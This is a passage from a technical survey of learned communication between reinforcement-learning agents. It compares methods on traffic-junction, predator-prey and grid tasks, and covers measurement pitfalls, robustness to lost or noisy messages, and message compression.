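Lin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, none of them a traffic junction. In the first, two agents each saw a photograph from one of ten classes and had five steps to tell each other which class it was. In the second, two agents that saw only the 3-by-3 block around them had to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door first ended the episode without a reward. In the third, three agents searched a 15-by-15 grid for a goal, and the researchers measured how many steps they took.

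The table gives averages over ten training runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals. "Reward with incentives" adds the incentives for signaling and listening from *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

| How agents learned their messages | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal search (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.10 | 169 ± 27 |
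| Reward | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 185 ± 25 |
| Reward with incentives | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 158 ± 12 |
| Autoencoder | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 104 ± 20 |

Agents that learned their messages from reward alone, essentially RIAL with separate weights, did hardly better than agents that sent no messages. Agents that used the autoencoder nearly solved the door task and shortened the search by more than a third.

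Its reward on the photographs was much lower, at 0.35 out of 1. One possible reason is that rebuilding a photograph's features requires information about its background and colors as well as its class, and the loss doesn't give more weight to the part the other agent needs.

Lin and colleagues tried training the messages on reward as well, by adding a second network that learned what to send. Performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in the goal search. They suspect that the change brought back the joint exploration problem.

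### Messages about the same situation

An autoencoder uses only one agent's view. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* introduced CACL, a method that also uses the messages an agent receives. CACL treats messages sent close together in time as partial views of one situation and trains each agent to make them similar. This is contrastive learning, which makes related items more similar and unrelated ones less similar.

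For a message m, the related messages are those that any agent sent within five time steps of it in the same episode. The loss for m is

−log [exp(m · h / 0.1) / Σ exp(m · k / 0.1)], averaged over all related messages h

where the sum runs over all other messages k in the training batch, including those from other episodes. Every message has length 1, so the product m · h measures how closely two messages point in the same direction.

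With one related message and one unrelated one, the loss is about 0.02 if their products with m are 0.9 and 0.5, respectively, and about 4 if the products are swapped. The agent therefore learns to send messages that resemble its teammates' messages from the same moment. The reward trains only its driving, and the agent shares neither weights nor gradients with the others.

The five-step window is a rough measure of similarity, because a car on a small grid can approach, cross and leave a junction within five steps, and other cars need to tell these stages apart. Even so, removing the window made results much worse in a predator-prey task.

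In that task, four predators had to surround two moving prey. CACL's agents caught both in 40 of 60 test episodes, compared with 31 for agents using autoencoders, 29 for silent agents and 20 for DIAL. The lead over autoencoders is suggestive, but it is based on only 60 episodes from six training runs.

CACL also did best at the junction, but this result is weaker evidence. It comes from the easy version with 3 by 3 vision, where cars already did well without messages.

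However, CACL did give the cars a common code. When different cars in a team received the same observations, the similarity of their messages averaged 0.98, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.80 for autoencoders and 0.69 for DIAL. In the one-feature example, a car that uses the first symbol for "blocked" and a car that uses it for "clear" both have zero loss. Teammates trained with autoencoders can therefore develop different codes, and each listener has to learn them all.

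### What SCALE-COMM's cars share

*SCALE-COMM* extends this approach with warehouse robots in mind. Its main loss compares one agent's message with the internal codes of other agents in similar situations. Another loss pulls each message toward one of a limited set of reference vectors, so that a recurring event such as a blocked aisle gets a consistent code. Other terms keep the codes stable over time. The method took about 77 percent longer to run than simpler ones.

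The paper doesn't give the grid size, the number of cars or how far they could see for the junction test in which the cars succeeded over 99 percent of the time. The comparison methods and the three benchmark tasks are the same as in CACL's tests, so this was probably the easy version again. CommNet had already reached 99.7 percent on that version in 2016. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works at busier junctions.

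All of SCALE-COMM's agents use the same encoder and attention weights, so it isn't evidence about separately trained cars either. At run time, each agent acts on its own internal code, which training has aligned with the others', and the agents don't explicitly pass messages to each other. The method's success may therefore owe more to better representations than to communication.

CACL and the autoencoder method come much closer to the case of competing carmakers, but within each experiment, all agents still have the same network design and training loss, and they practice together from the start. Lin and colleagues list the identical design as a limitation, since real systems may differ.

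### A car about to brake

Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents indiscriminately report what they see. A description of the sender's view may leave out what another car most needs to know, such as what the sender is about to do.

Suppose car A is at the edge of a crossing, with car C behind it. Half the time, car B is coming from the side and A brakes for it. If C drives on while A brakes, C hits A. The penalties are the same as in the earlier two-car example, 10 for a collision and 1 for braking. C therefore loses 5 on average if it always drives on and 1 if it always brakes. If A announced whether it was about to brake, C would brake only when necessary and lose 0.5 on average.

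Car A cannot see car B and brakes because of B's message. But A's autoencoder message depends only on A's view, which is the same whether or not A is about to brake, so car C receives the same message in both cases.

C can still work out what A will do if it also receives B's message and has learned that A yields to cars from B's road. Descriptions may therefore be enough among cars that trained together and all receive each other's messages, but not if B is out of C's radio range, or if A comes from another maker and C hasn't learned A's rules.

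Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) argue in *IntNet* that sharing encoded observations is not enough for safe driving. Their simulated cars communicate in two rounds. In the first, each car sends its encoded observation and the probabilities it gave to its possible actions at the previous step. In the second, it sends the probabilities it expects to give those actions over the next two steps. The cars collided less often than cars using earlier communication methods in tests on highways, merging lanes and a four-way intersection.

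*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compares messages learned from reward with messages that share plans. Two agents in a grid world had to occupy two different goals. In one version, each agent sent a single bit whose meaning it learned from reward. These bits made little difference. With full vision on a 6-by-6 grid, the agents succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, and 88.6 percent when the researchers replaced every message with a zero. In the other version, each agent used a learned model of the world to simulate its own next steps and compressed this plan into a message. Agents that shared plans did better, particularly as the task became more complex. But their messages could also hold more than one bit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of sharing plans.

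Sending more of what the agent sees does not solve the problem. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents in a predator-prey task that broadcast their complete raw observations did worse than those that sent short descriptions of where the prey was, although the raw observations contained more information. A useful message has to leave things out. An autoencoder does this, but its training doesn't take into account what matters to the receiver.

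### When strangers meet

Cars from different makers would meet on the road without having trained together, and neither the autoencoder nor CACL prepares them for this. CACL's messages are four numbers each, and its loss depends only on the dot products between messages. If every car in a team reordered the four numbers in its messages in the same way, the loss would not change. Two separately trained teams can therefore each have a consistent code and still not understand each other.

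*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* tested teams that mixed agents from different training runs. In the predator-prey task, mixed CACL teams averaged a reward of −17, compared with −23 for DIAL and −38 for autoencoders. A team that never attempted a capture would score higher than all three. In a goal search with a limit of 512 steps, mixed CACL teams took 469. In later tests for SCALE-COMM, CACL agents that had trained together took about 175.

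Mixed teams may fail because their members misread each other's messages or because they have learned to move differently. Toquebiau and colleagues compared teams of four predators, ranging from teams that had trained together to teams whose members all came from different training runs. Mixing did very little harm to teams that sent no messages, but teams with learned codes, including autoencoder codes, did clearly worse when mixed. This suggests that the codes caused much of the drop in performance.

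### Learning a stranger's code on the spot

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, distinguish a code that agents fix during training from one they establish after meeting. They studied the difference in a game with three possible observations and five symbols. A teacher and a student first see all three observations together, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees one of the observations and has to tell the student which one it saw.

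There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to give the three observations different symbols. Agents that trained with copies of themselves memorized one of these codes and ignored the teaching phase. They played perfectly with their own copies but succeeded only 39 percent of the time with agents they had not trained with, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

Cope and Schoots then made memorizing useless by randomizing the channel during training. In the first method, the channel swapped the symbols according to a new random rule in each game. A teacher's 2 might arrive as a 5 throughout one game and as a 1 throughout the next, so the student had to learn the code again from each game's teaching phase. Its success rate with partners it had not trained with rose to 96 percent.

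The second method replaced individual symbols at random. When each symbol had a 30 percent chance of being replaced, agents succeeded with strangers 98 percent of the time. When the channel replaced every symbol, success fell to 49 percent because teachers no longer learned to create a clear code. This method also needed extra training losses to make the agents follow the code from the teaching phase.

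Cars approaching a junction have no such teaching phase. A car could perhaps learn another maker's code by watching which messages come before braking, but it would need several encounters, and one mistake can cause a crash.

### Codes that strangers can guess

Another approach is to make independently trained agents more likely to arrive at the same code. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) did this in a guessing game where agents drew sketches instead of sending symbols. Kim trained 16 groups separately, then tested senders from one group with receivers from another. Each receiver chose among ten pictures, so random guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time.

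With handwritten digits, success between agents from different groups rose from 23 percent when each group had one agent to 90 percent when each had 256. With photographs, it rose from 16 percent to 46 percent in groups of 64, where success within a group was about 60 percent. Agents with many partners cannot rely on one partner's quirks, and their sketches came to resemble the pictures more closely. Agents from other groups could use this resemblance without knowing the group's private code. Giving only one side many partners, such as one receiver with many senders, helped much less.

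Symbols and lists of numbers do not resemble anything, so larger groups may not help cars that use them as much. But cars have some common reference points. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained agents to align their visual attention on prominent objects in the scene, which improved their coordination with unknown partners, though the work concerns actions rather than messages. IntNet's action probabilities could also serve as a reference point, since a 90 percent chance of braking can mean the same thing in every car if the makers agree on the list of actions.

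Carmakers could also agree on a shared vocabulary. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests language models that have not worked together before and communicate in ordinary language, because codes tuned to one team and task may not work with others. Toquebiau and colleagues taught their predator agents just six words, "prey", "center" and the four compass directions, while the agents learned to hunt. These agents had the highest success rate however the teams were mixed, and their rate fell only moderately when all four members came from different training runs.

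In another version, agents sent lists of numbers that training had made similar to a language model's representations of the same descriptions. Mixing them with separately trained agents hurt their performance about as much as it did for agents with an unguided code. Agents using the six-word language worked better with separately trained partners, but the researchers had to choose its vocabulary and write rules for describing every observation, so the code was no longer emergent.

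## How to tell whether agents communicate

Researchers knew what each word meant in the six-word language they taught predators, but when agents develop their own code, researchers have to work out from behavior whether the messages do anything. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, by Ryan Lowe, Jakob Foerster and colleagues, describes a case in which messages look meaningful but have no effect.

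### Messages that changed nothing

The experiment used matrix games, in which a table lists the reward each agent gets for every combination of actions. In the smallest version, two agents had two actions each. One agent sent one of four symbols, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. Both could see the whole table. Their rewards differed, so their interests only partly overlapped.

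When the table stayed the same in every round, the agents learned no code. Lowe and colleagues then filled in a new table at random each round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict. After 250,000 rounds, one agent's symbol clearly indicated what it was about to do.

The other agent hardly ever used this information. In 89 percent of the smallest games, changing the symbol had almost no effect on what the receiver did, and with eight actions per agent this rose to 99.9 percent. The researchers also trained agents while replacing every symbol with a random one before it reached the receiver. These agents earned about as much reward as those whose symbols were delivered (1.42 per round in the smallest games, compared with 1.43), and the symbols they chose still predicted their actions.

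The table shows how strongly symbols predicted the sender's next action. Zero means that they revealed nothing.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The effect arose because messages and actions came from the same internal layers, which had learned to sort situations by the best action. Any output attached to those layers, even one with random weights, would partly reflect that sorting. Giving messages their own network removed most of the effect.

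The receiver had little reason to use the messages because it could already see the payoff table. Lowe and colleagues trained networks to predict an agent's action and found that including the agent's message barely improved the predictions.

CommNet's and IC3Net's cars also compute their messages and their driving from the same hidden state, so their messages would probably reflect whether they were about to brake even if no other car listened. But a car that cannot see the others has much more to gain from listening than the agents Lowe and colleagues studied. Lowe and colleagues claim only that studies which look at messages alone would miss their result, not that the result is common.

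### Signaling and listening

The paper therefore separates two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages during an episode depend statistically on its observations or its actions. It shows positive listening if there is at least one message m for which

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the agent's policy when it observes o and receives message m, and 0 is a blank message. The bars denote the distance between the trajectories that the policy would produce with m and with the blank message.

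Nearly every agent with a communication channel meets the definitions of signaling and listening to some degree. An agent would count as listening even if it only reacted oddly to a blank message because it had never received one in training. Researchers therefore need to measure how much agents signal and listen. Lowe and colleagues found that most measures then in use captured only signaling.

### Three measures

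Three of the measures rely on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))], summed over all actions a and messages m

They differ in whose action a is and in how they calculate the probabilities.

- **Speaker consistency** uses the sender's own next action. p(a, m) is the share of episodes in which an agent sends m and then does a. This is the measure in the table above.
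- **Instantaneous coordination** uses the receiver's next action and again counts over all episodes.
- **Causal influence of communication (CIC)** also uses the receiver's action, but holds the situation fixed and tries every message in it. With agent 1 as the receiver and agent 2 as the sender, p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) · π₂(m | o₂). The measure is the average over many situations.

Instantaneous coordination can miss a listener completely. Suppose car A announces truthfully whether it will choose gas or brake, each half the time. In half the episodes, car B is right behind A and should do the same. In the other half, B is on the crossing road and should do the opposite. B follows this rule without fail, so these four cases are equally likely:

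| B's position | A's message | B's action |
|---|---|---|
| Behind A | Gas | Gas |
| Behind A | Brake | Brake |
| On the crossing road | Gas | Brake |
| On the crossing road | Brake | Gas |

Over all episodes, each pairing of message and action has probability 1/4. Each message and each action has probability 1/2, so every term contains log(0.25 / 0.25), which is zero. Instantaneous coordination is therefore zero, even though B obeys every message.

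CIC looks at one position at a time. When B is behind A, only two pairings occur, each with probability 1/2, and the sum is

2 × 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.25) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The result is the same on the crossing road, so CIC is 0.69, the highest value possible with two actions.

The CIC values that Lowe and colleagues published seem to include an added constant. By the formula, a message without influence scores zero, but their lowest possible value is 1.386 with four symbols and 2.303 with ten, which are the logarithms of 4 and 10. Subtracting these logarithms leaves an average of 0.022 in the smallest games and 0.000 in the largest, which fits their conclusion that the agents barely listened. The added constant also means that CIC values from different papers may not be comparable.

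CIC would be harder to calculate at the junction. When messages are lists of real numbers, there are too many to test them all, and a warning may affect a car several steps later. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages and following nearby agents for a limited time. The rule that Ding and colleagues used to decide when cars should request messages is similar to CIC, since it estimates how much incoming messages change a car's action probabilities.

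A high CIC does not show that messages help, because a car that brakes needlessly whenever it receives a certain signal would also score highly. Some researchers also reward agents for a high CIC during training. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020) argues that this favors messages that work as commands for the next step, whereas people often store what they hear and use it much later, or never.

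### Better driving or better messages

Most papers on the traffic junction rely on a simpler test, comparing how often cars succeed with and without a communication channel. Lowe and colleagues recommend always reporting this comparison, and they consider a higher reward good evidence of communication if adding the channel is the only change. But the training method often changes too.

In a task where seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks, the training method made far more difference than the messages did. Ding and colleagues tested MADDPG, a method whose critics use information from all agents during training but whose agents send no messages afterward. Its agents occupied 4.25 landmarks on average, compared with 0.88 for TarMAC and 0.76 for IC3Net, which both use messages. When Ding and colleagues built on MADDPG and let agents communicate with everyone they could see, the average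 rose only to 4.69.

Adding a communication channel makes the network larger, even if the training method stays the same. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that this extra capacity may help agents learn even if they never communicate. It can also hinder learning. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky tested listeners that had time to search only one of two corridors for a flag. One listener with a recurrent network did no better than the 50 percent expected without messages, and the researchers suspect that it had too many weights to train.

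Switching off the channel after training is also inconclusive. Neural networks often perform badly on unfamiliar inputs, so cars that suddenly receive zeros may crash even if their messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training a separate team without a channel from the start. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the two teams' networks still differ in capacity. Training a third team with a full-sized channel that delivers random messages, as Lowe and colleagues did in the matrix games, would address both problems.

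### What silent cars can do

How much messages can help at a junction depends first on what the cars can see. The table gives success rates in percent for cars that could not communicate.

| Study | Vision | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 3 by 3 | 84 | 79 to 91 | 73 |
| Das and colleagues | 3 by 3 | 85 | – | 74 |
| Singh and colleagues | None | 30 | 3 | 35 to 47 |
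| Ding and colleagues | None | – | 79 | 48 |

With 3 by 3 vision, cars that don't communicate already succeed in roughly three quarters of episodes or more, so even perfect messages could add at most 27 percentage points. On the easy junction, removing their vision lowers their success rate from about 85 percent to 30 percent. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reproduced the lower figure almost exactly, at 30.3 percent, and its cars reached 97 percent with an unlimited channel.

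Even blind cars seldom collide in light traffic, so blindness alone does not guarantee that cars need messages. This probably explains why the two medium scores for blind cars are so far apart.

Messages can remain useful even when agents see more of their surroundings. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested CommNet in a combat game between two teams of five. When each agent saw a 3 by 3 area, messages raised the win rate from 34 to 45 percent, though the results with messages varied widely between runs. With a 5 by 5 area, messages raised it from 61 to 73 percent. The gain was about the same, perhaps because the agents still had to agree on whom to attack.

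### Why rankings do not carry over

The same method can also score very differently from one paper to the next. These are success rates in percent for blind cars.

| Study | Junction | No messages | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Medium | 3.4 | 54.3 | 89.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Medium | – | 78.8 | 90.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | Medium | 79.2 | – | 78.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | Hard | 35.0 to 47.0 | 50.2 | 72.4 |
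| Liu and colleagues | Hard | – | 6.5 | 70.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | Hard | 48.1 | – | 40.5 |

On the medium junction, IC3Net scores 86 points higher than silent cars in one study and 1 point lower in another. IC3Net outscored CommNet in both direct comparisons on that junction, but CommNet looks slightly better if one takes its score from Liu and colleagues and IC3Net's from Ding and colleagues. On the hard junction, CommNet's score from Liu and colleagues is far below what even silent cars scored elsewhere.

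Papers also use the same name for different versions of the junction. *AC2C* (2023) tests blind cars on a "hard" version with a 9 by 9 grid and an arrival probability of 0.2, whereas the original has an 18 by 18 grid and an arrival probability of 0.05. A score on this version doesn't show how the same cars would do on the original.

Even so, some papers copy scores from others. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* compares its results with scores for CommNet and TarMAC taken from the TarMAC paper, and concludes that its method does better. But its silent cars also beat TarMAC's copied score on the hard junction, which can only be due to training or to details of the setup. In the paper's own tests in heavier traffic, cars that communicated but were trained with a simpler method succeeded 94.3 percent of the time, less often than the silent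 cars.

### Which tasks need messages

Researchers may be testing communication on tasks that agents can solve without it. For this reason, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, leave out the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of battle scenarios. In earlier work they cite, agents that learned independently and never communicated solved many of these scenarios, because each agent could see enough of the battle to work out what its teammates were doing. They think this largely holds for the newer version of the benchmark too, since agents can infer the team's strategy and the enemy's position from what they see. They want tasks in which agents do badly unless they share information, so they use the traffic junction, predator-prey and a football simulator.

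Singh and colleagues' experiments in an older StarCraft game support part of this argument. When ten soldiers fought three stronger enemies, silent agents won 75 percent of the time and IC3Net agents won 87 percent. Soldiers that could see the whole map and followed a fixed rule of attacking the closest enemy won 77 percent. Singh and colleagues concluded that the fight is fairly easy for units that stay together.

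In a StarCraft search task, however, IC3Net succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for silent agents with the same individual rewards. CommNet, whose agents shared a reward, succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for silent agents that also shared a reward. CommNet's agents tended to gather in one place and then search together, which wasted time. A StarCraft task may therefore depend heavily on messages, and a communication channel may also make a team worse. Whether a task needs communication depends on the particular scenario rather than the game.

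The argument against StarCraft also applies to the junction when cars can see their surroundings. Kapoor and colleagues say their cars observe the local area around them. They tested a way of shortening messages on several methods. With a general-purpose network on the hard junction, it cut the number of bits about 180,000-fold, while the success rate changed by 0.04 percent, well within the margin of error. They regard this as nearly lossless compression, but the result would be the same if the cars had never needed the messages. Only a comparison with cars that send no messages could tell the two explanations apart, and they don't report one.

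In their hard predator-prey task, a 7,600-fold cut lowered the same network's success rate by about 10 percent, so at least some of the messages there probably mattered. The need for messages is clearer in a smaller test of theirs, where a speaker knew which of six places in a grid was the goal and a listener had to go there. With enough bits, the pair always succeeded. When a heavy penalty left only a few bits per episode, success fell to about 55 percent. A listener that ignored the speaker could have done nearly as well by always going to the most common goal, which was correct 51.5 percent of the time.

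### What a convincing study reports

A convincing study of the junction would compare a team that sends messages with a silent team that has the same training method, rewards and traffic. It would report the vision range, grid size, arrival rate and episode length, and repeat training several times because results can vary widely between runs. It would include a team that receives random messages, to rule out the effect of a larger network. It would also change individual messages in otherwise identical situations and measure what the receivers do at the next step and later.

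The weights a network gives to incoming messages are a weaker check. If they are all zero, the agent cannot be listening. But in the matrix games, agents gave messages about as much weight as the payoff table, yet hardly used them. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky reported both these weights and CIC, along with a success rate above 50 percent, the most possible without messages. Together these results make a good case that their listener used the messages, though each would be weak evidence alone.

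Only some studies from 2025 and 2026 include a comparison with agents that don't communicate. Parada and colleagues tested silent cars in their three driving scenarios, and the comparison changes the interpretation of their other results. The table gives the percentage of cars that arrived safely in each scenario.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.6 ± 3.6 | 65.3 ± 8.4 | 10.3 ± 6.4 |
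| IC3Net | 59.5 ± 6.1 | 70.7 ± 6.3 | 10.5 ± 8.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 ± 8.4 | 41.0 ± 8.2 | 26.3 ± 7.6 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 ± 8.1 | 75.4 ± 6.7 | 66.1 ± 10.1 |

Compared with the silent cars in the first row, there is no clear sign that IC3Net's messages helped in any of the three scenarios, though IC3Net would look moderately successful without that comparison. CommNet's cars did much worse than silent ones in the second scenario. Only MAGIC's cars did better than silent ones in all three, with a large lead in the third.

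Other recent studies add different checks. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* compared learned codes with silence and with a hand-designed code, and MUTE estimates how much each message helps the team. Hill and colleagues blanked out their agents' one-bit messages, which hardly changed the success rate. Such a small change is good evidence that the messages did little, although a large drop would have been ambiguous.

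## Lost, noisy, short and falsified messages

Researchers delete or scramble messages to find out whether agents use them. A poor radio link or an attacker can also disrupt messages in these ways. Most of the cars described so far trained and drove with a channel that delivered every message intact, so their success rates don't show what happens when messages are lost or altered.

In *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, Kontogiorgis and Bouroche (2024) tested CommNet, TarMAC, IC3Net and GA-Comm with unreliable communication between connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs). They used the easy version of the traffic junction task, with a vision range of one cell.

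### Noise and loss

The researchers trained each method once with a perfect channel and disturbed the messages only in testing. Each message had 128 numbers. In some tests they added random noise to the numbers. In others they deleted some of them (partial loss) or cut a car off from all incoming messages (whole loss). The table gives CommNet's success rate in percent, which was 99.8 without disturbance.

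| Disturbance | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 or 0.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Uniform noise, from 0 to 0.5 or 0.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Partial loss, probability 0.4 or 0.7 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Whole loss, probability 0.3 or 0.6 | 95.2 | 92.1 |
| Partial and whole loss together | 94.9 | 91.7 |

Noise hardly mattered, probably because the cars spread their information over many numbers. If 128 numbers all contribute to a warning, independent errors in them largely cancel out. The same redundancy would explain why the cars coped when 70 percent of the numbers were missing.

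When a whole message is lost, the receiving car has nothing from which to reconstruct it. The loss may also mislead the car, because the test replaces lost messages with zeros. Cars in the original CommNet experiments sent messages close to zero most of the time, so a car that misses a warning may receive much the same input as when no car has anything to report.

Cars with this much vision need little help from messages. In the earlier tests by Sukhbaatar and Das and their colleagues, silent cars succeeded about 85 percent of the time on the easy junction. If that also holds here, messages added about 15 percentage points, and the 8-point drop under the heaviest message loss erased more than half of that gain.

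The next table compares the four methods. The last column combines the weaker versions of partial and whole loss.

| Method | No disturbance | Gaussian noise (0.5) | Uniform noise (0 to 0.5) | Both kinds of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| IC3Net | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| GA-Comm | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| TarMAC | 91.4 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

IC3Net's cars had the fewest failures when messages went missing. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche suggest that its gate prepared them for this, since a closed gate also produces zeros. TarMAC's success rate fell the least, by about 0.01 points, which the researchers attribute to its architecture. But its cars may have made little use of their messages. They were the least successful with a perfect channel, and the study did not include cars that sent no messages for comparison. The researchers trained each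 method only once, so another training run might rank the methods differently.

### How averages and attention fail

When an agent combines messages using attention instead of a plain average, the damage from a lost message depends more on who sent it. Suppose car D receives messages from four other cars. A and B both send a 1 to warn of the same danger, and the other two send a 0. The average is 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 if either warning is lost. With attention, D might give A's message a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, for a total of 0.90. Losing B's message would lower the total only to 0.85, but losing A's would lower it to 0.05.

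If D knows that a message is missing, it can partly compensate by averaging or weighting only the three messages that arrived. B's warning then counts for a third with either method. A receiver that treats the missing message as a zero can't make this correction.

When messages are averaged, noise changes only their content, but with TarMAC's attention it can also change a message's signature, which determines how much the content counts. In the earlier example of car D's query, an error of −0.5 in the first number of A's signature would cut A's weight from 0.85 to 0.66.

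The junction tests can't confirm this difference, because whole loss removed all of a car's messages at once, leaving none to average or weight. Of all the methods tested, GA-Comm also lost the most and TarMAC the least, though both use attention.

### When long messages crowd each other out

A channel can also lose messages because it is too busy. The 2023 paper *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* simulates a channel with 512 slots per time step, each holding one bit. Every message goes into a randomly chosen block of slots, and when two messages overlap, the channel drops both. A 32-bit message has 16 possible places but a 128-bit one has only 4, so long messages collide much more often.

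Blind cars at the easy junction succeeded 87 percent of the time with 32-bit messages and 65 percent with 128-bit messages. Based on the published counts, about 84 percent of the short messages and 47 percent of the long ones arrived. The long messages still delivered more than twice as many bits per step, so the cars did better when they received less information from more of the other cars.

The paper's own method lets each car choose its message length. At the junction this was unreliable, with an average success rate of 83 percent and a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. It worked better in a task where four agents each saw a quarter of a handwritten digit. The length itself carried information in that task, and agents that chose their message length but could send only zeros did better than agents that sent real content at random lengths.

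### How many bits a car needs

Even 32 bits is more than a car needs to report its position and route. The standard junction has 12 routes of about 14 cells each, or about 168 combinations of route and position. Eight bits are enough, since they can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The hard grid has 56 routes and would need 10 or 11 bits. A message of 128 numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, takes up 4,096 bits.

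Cars with a memory could send even fewer bits. A new car could announce its route in 4 bits and then send one bit per step to indicate whether it moved, so a 14-step trip would take about 18 bits instead of 112. But if another car misses a single update, it may have the sender's position wrong for the rest of the trip, whereas a full 8-bit report corrects the error one step later.

The method that Kapoor and colleagues tested lets agents learn how much precision each message deserves. It is called differentiable discrete communication learning, or DDCL, and it makes backpropagation possible even though the messages are discrete. The sender's network produces a real number z. Sender and receiver also share a random number ε between −δ/2 and δ/2, where δ is the width of a rounding step. The sender transmits the whole number

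m = (z + ε)/δ, rounded down

and the receiver reconstructs

ẑ = δ(m + ½) − ε

Suppose δ is 0.1, z is 0.73 and ε is 0.04. Then (0.73 + 0.04)/0.1 is 7.7, so the sender transmits 7. The receiver computes 0.1 × 7.5 − 0.04 = 0.71, which is off by 0.02. Kapoor and colleagues prove that the error is at most δ/2 and doesn't depend on z. During training, the receiver gets z plus random noise, so its error signal can flow straight back to the sender. DDCL's messages keep the same form after training, unlike DIAL's, which shrink to single bits.

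Larger whole numbers take more bits, so the method adds a penalty for each number sent:

log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

This is an estimate of the bits required. It gives about 4 bits for z = 0.73, 1.6 bits for z = 0.1 and 0 bits for z = 0. If a car gave each of the 168 combinations of route and position its own signal, spaced 0.1 apart on both sides of zero, the signals farthest from zero would need about 7.4 bits. A car therefore gets a smaller penalty if it uses small signals in common situations, and if it uses the same signal for situations that other cars don't need to tell apart, such as different positions after the crossing.

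In the small test where a speaker told a listener which of six places was the goal, the speaker used 0.25 bits for the most common goal and about 16 for the rarest. The average was 4.75 bits, which is less than the 6 needed to name any cell of the 8-by-8 grid but more than the 3 needed to pick from a fixed list of the six goals.

DDCL's effect at the junction depended on the network. On the hard version, it cut IC3Net's communication more than 30-fold and raised its success rate by 6 percent relative to the original. With DDCL, TarMAC used about a twelfth of the bits, but its success rate fell by 6 percent. On the medium version, a general-purpose network with DDCL used 45,000 times fewer bits with no measurable change in success. That reduction would shrink a 4,096-bit message to less than a tenth of a bit on average, too little even to report whether a car moved, which adds to the suspicion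 that these cars barely needed messages.

DDCL has its own weakness on an unreliable link, because both cars must generate the same ε at the same moment. If their random number generators fall out of sync, the largest possible error triples. Kapoor and colleagues list the need for shared randomness as a limitation.

### Shorter messages without a smaller memory

In CommNet and IC3Net, each car uses one hidden state for both messages and driving, so shrinking that state to shorten the message also leaves less room for the car's own observations. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* avoids this with SLIM, a method in which the car passes its encoded observation directly to its policy while a separate module compresses a copy into the message.

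With messages of 64 numbers, SLIM's blind cars succeeded 99.3 percent of the time on the easy junction and 97.2 percent on the medium one. Reducing the messages step by step to a single number caused only a minor drop at the junction, while most other methods deteriorated much more. A single number is less restrictive than it sounds, because its 32 bits have room for four copies of a car's position and route. TarMAC's results with one-number values also suggested this.

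The comparison with other methods is less convincing. CommNet reached only 31 percent on the easy junction but 77 percent on the medium one, and Singh and colleagues had reported 93 percent for CommNet on the easy junction. Some of SLIM's lead may therefore come from poor tuning of the other methods.

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) penalizes the entropy of messages during training to try to make them more compact. Entropy here measures how evenly a single message's magnitude is spread across its numbers. A message with one nonzero number and 127 zeros has an entropy of 0, and one with 128 equal numbers has an entropy of 7. Entropy more commonly measures how unpredictable a message is, which sets a lower limit on the bits needed to send it.

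The penalty raised success rates on the easy junction for four of the five methods tested, all with one round of communication.

| Method | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 74% | 90% |
| TarMAC | 76% | 96% |
| IC3Net | 85% | 98% |
| MAGIC | 89% | over 99.9% |
| GA-Comm | 94% | 94% |

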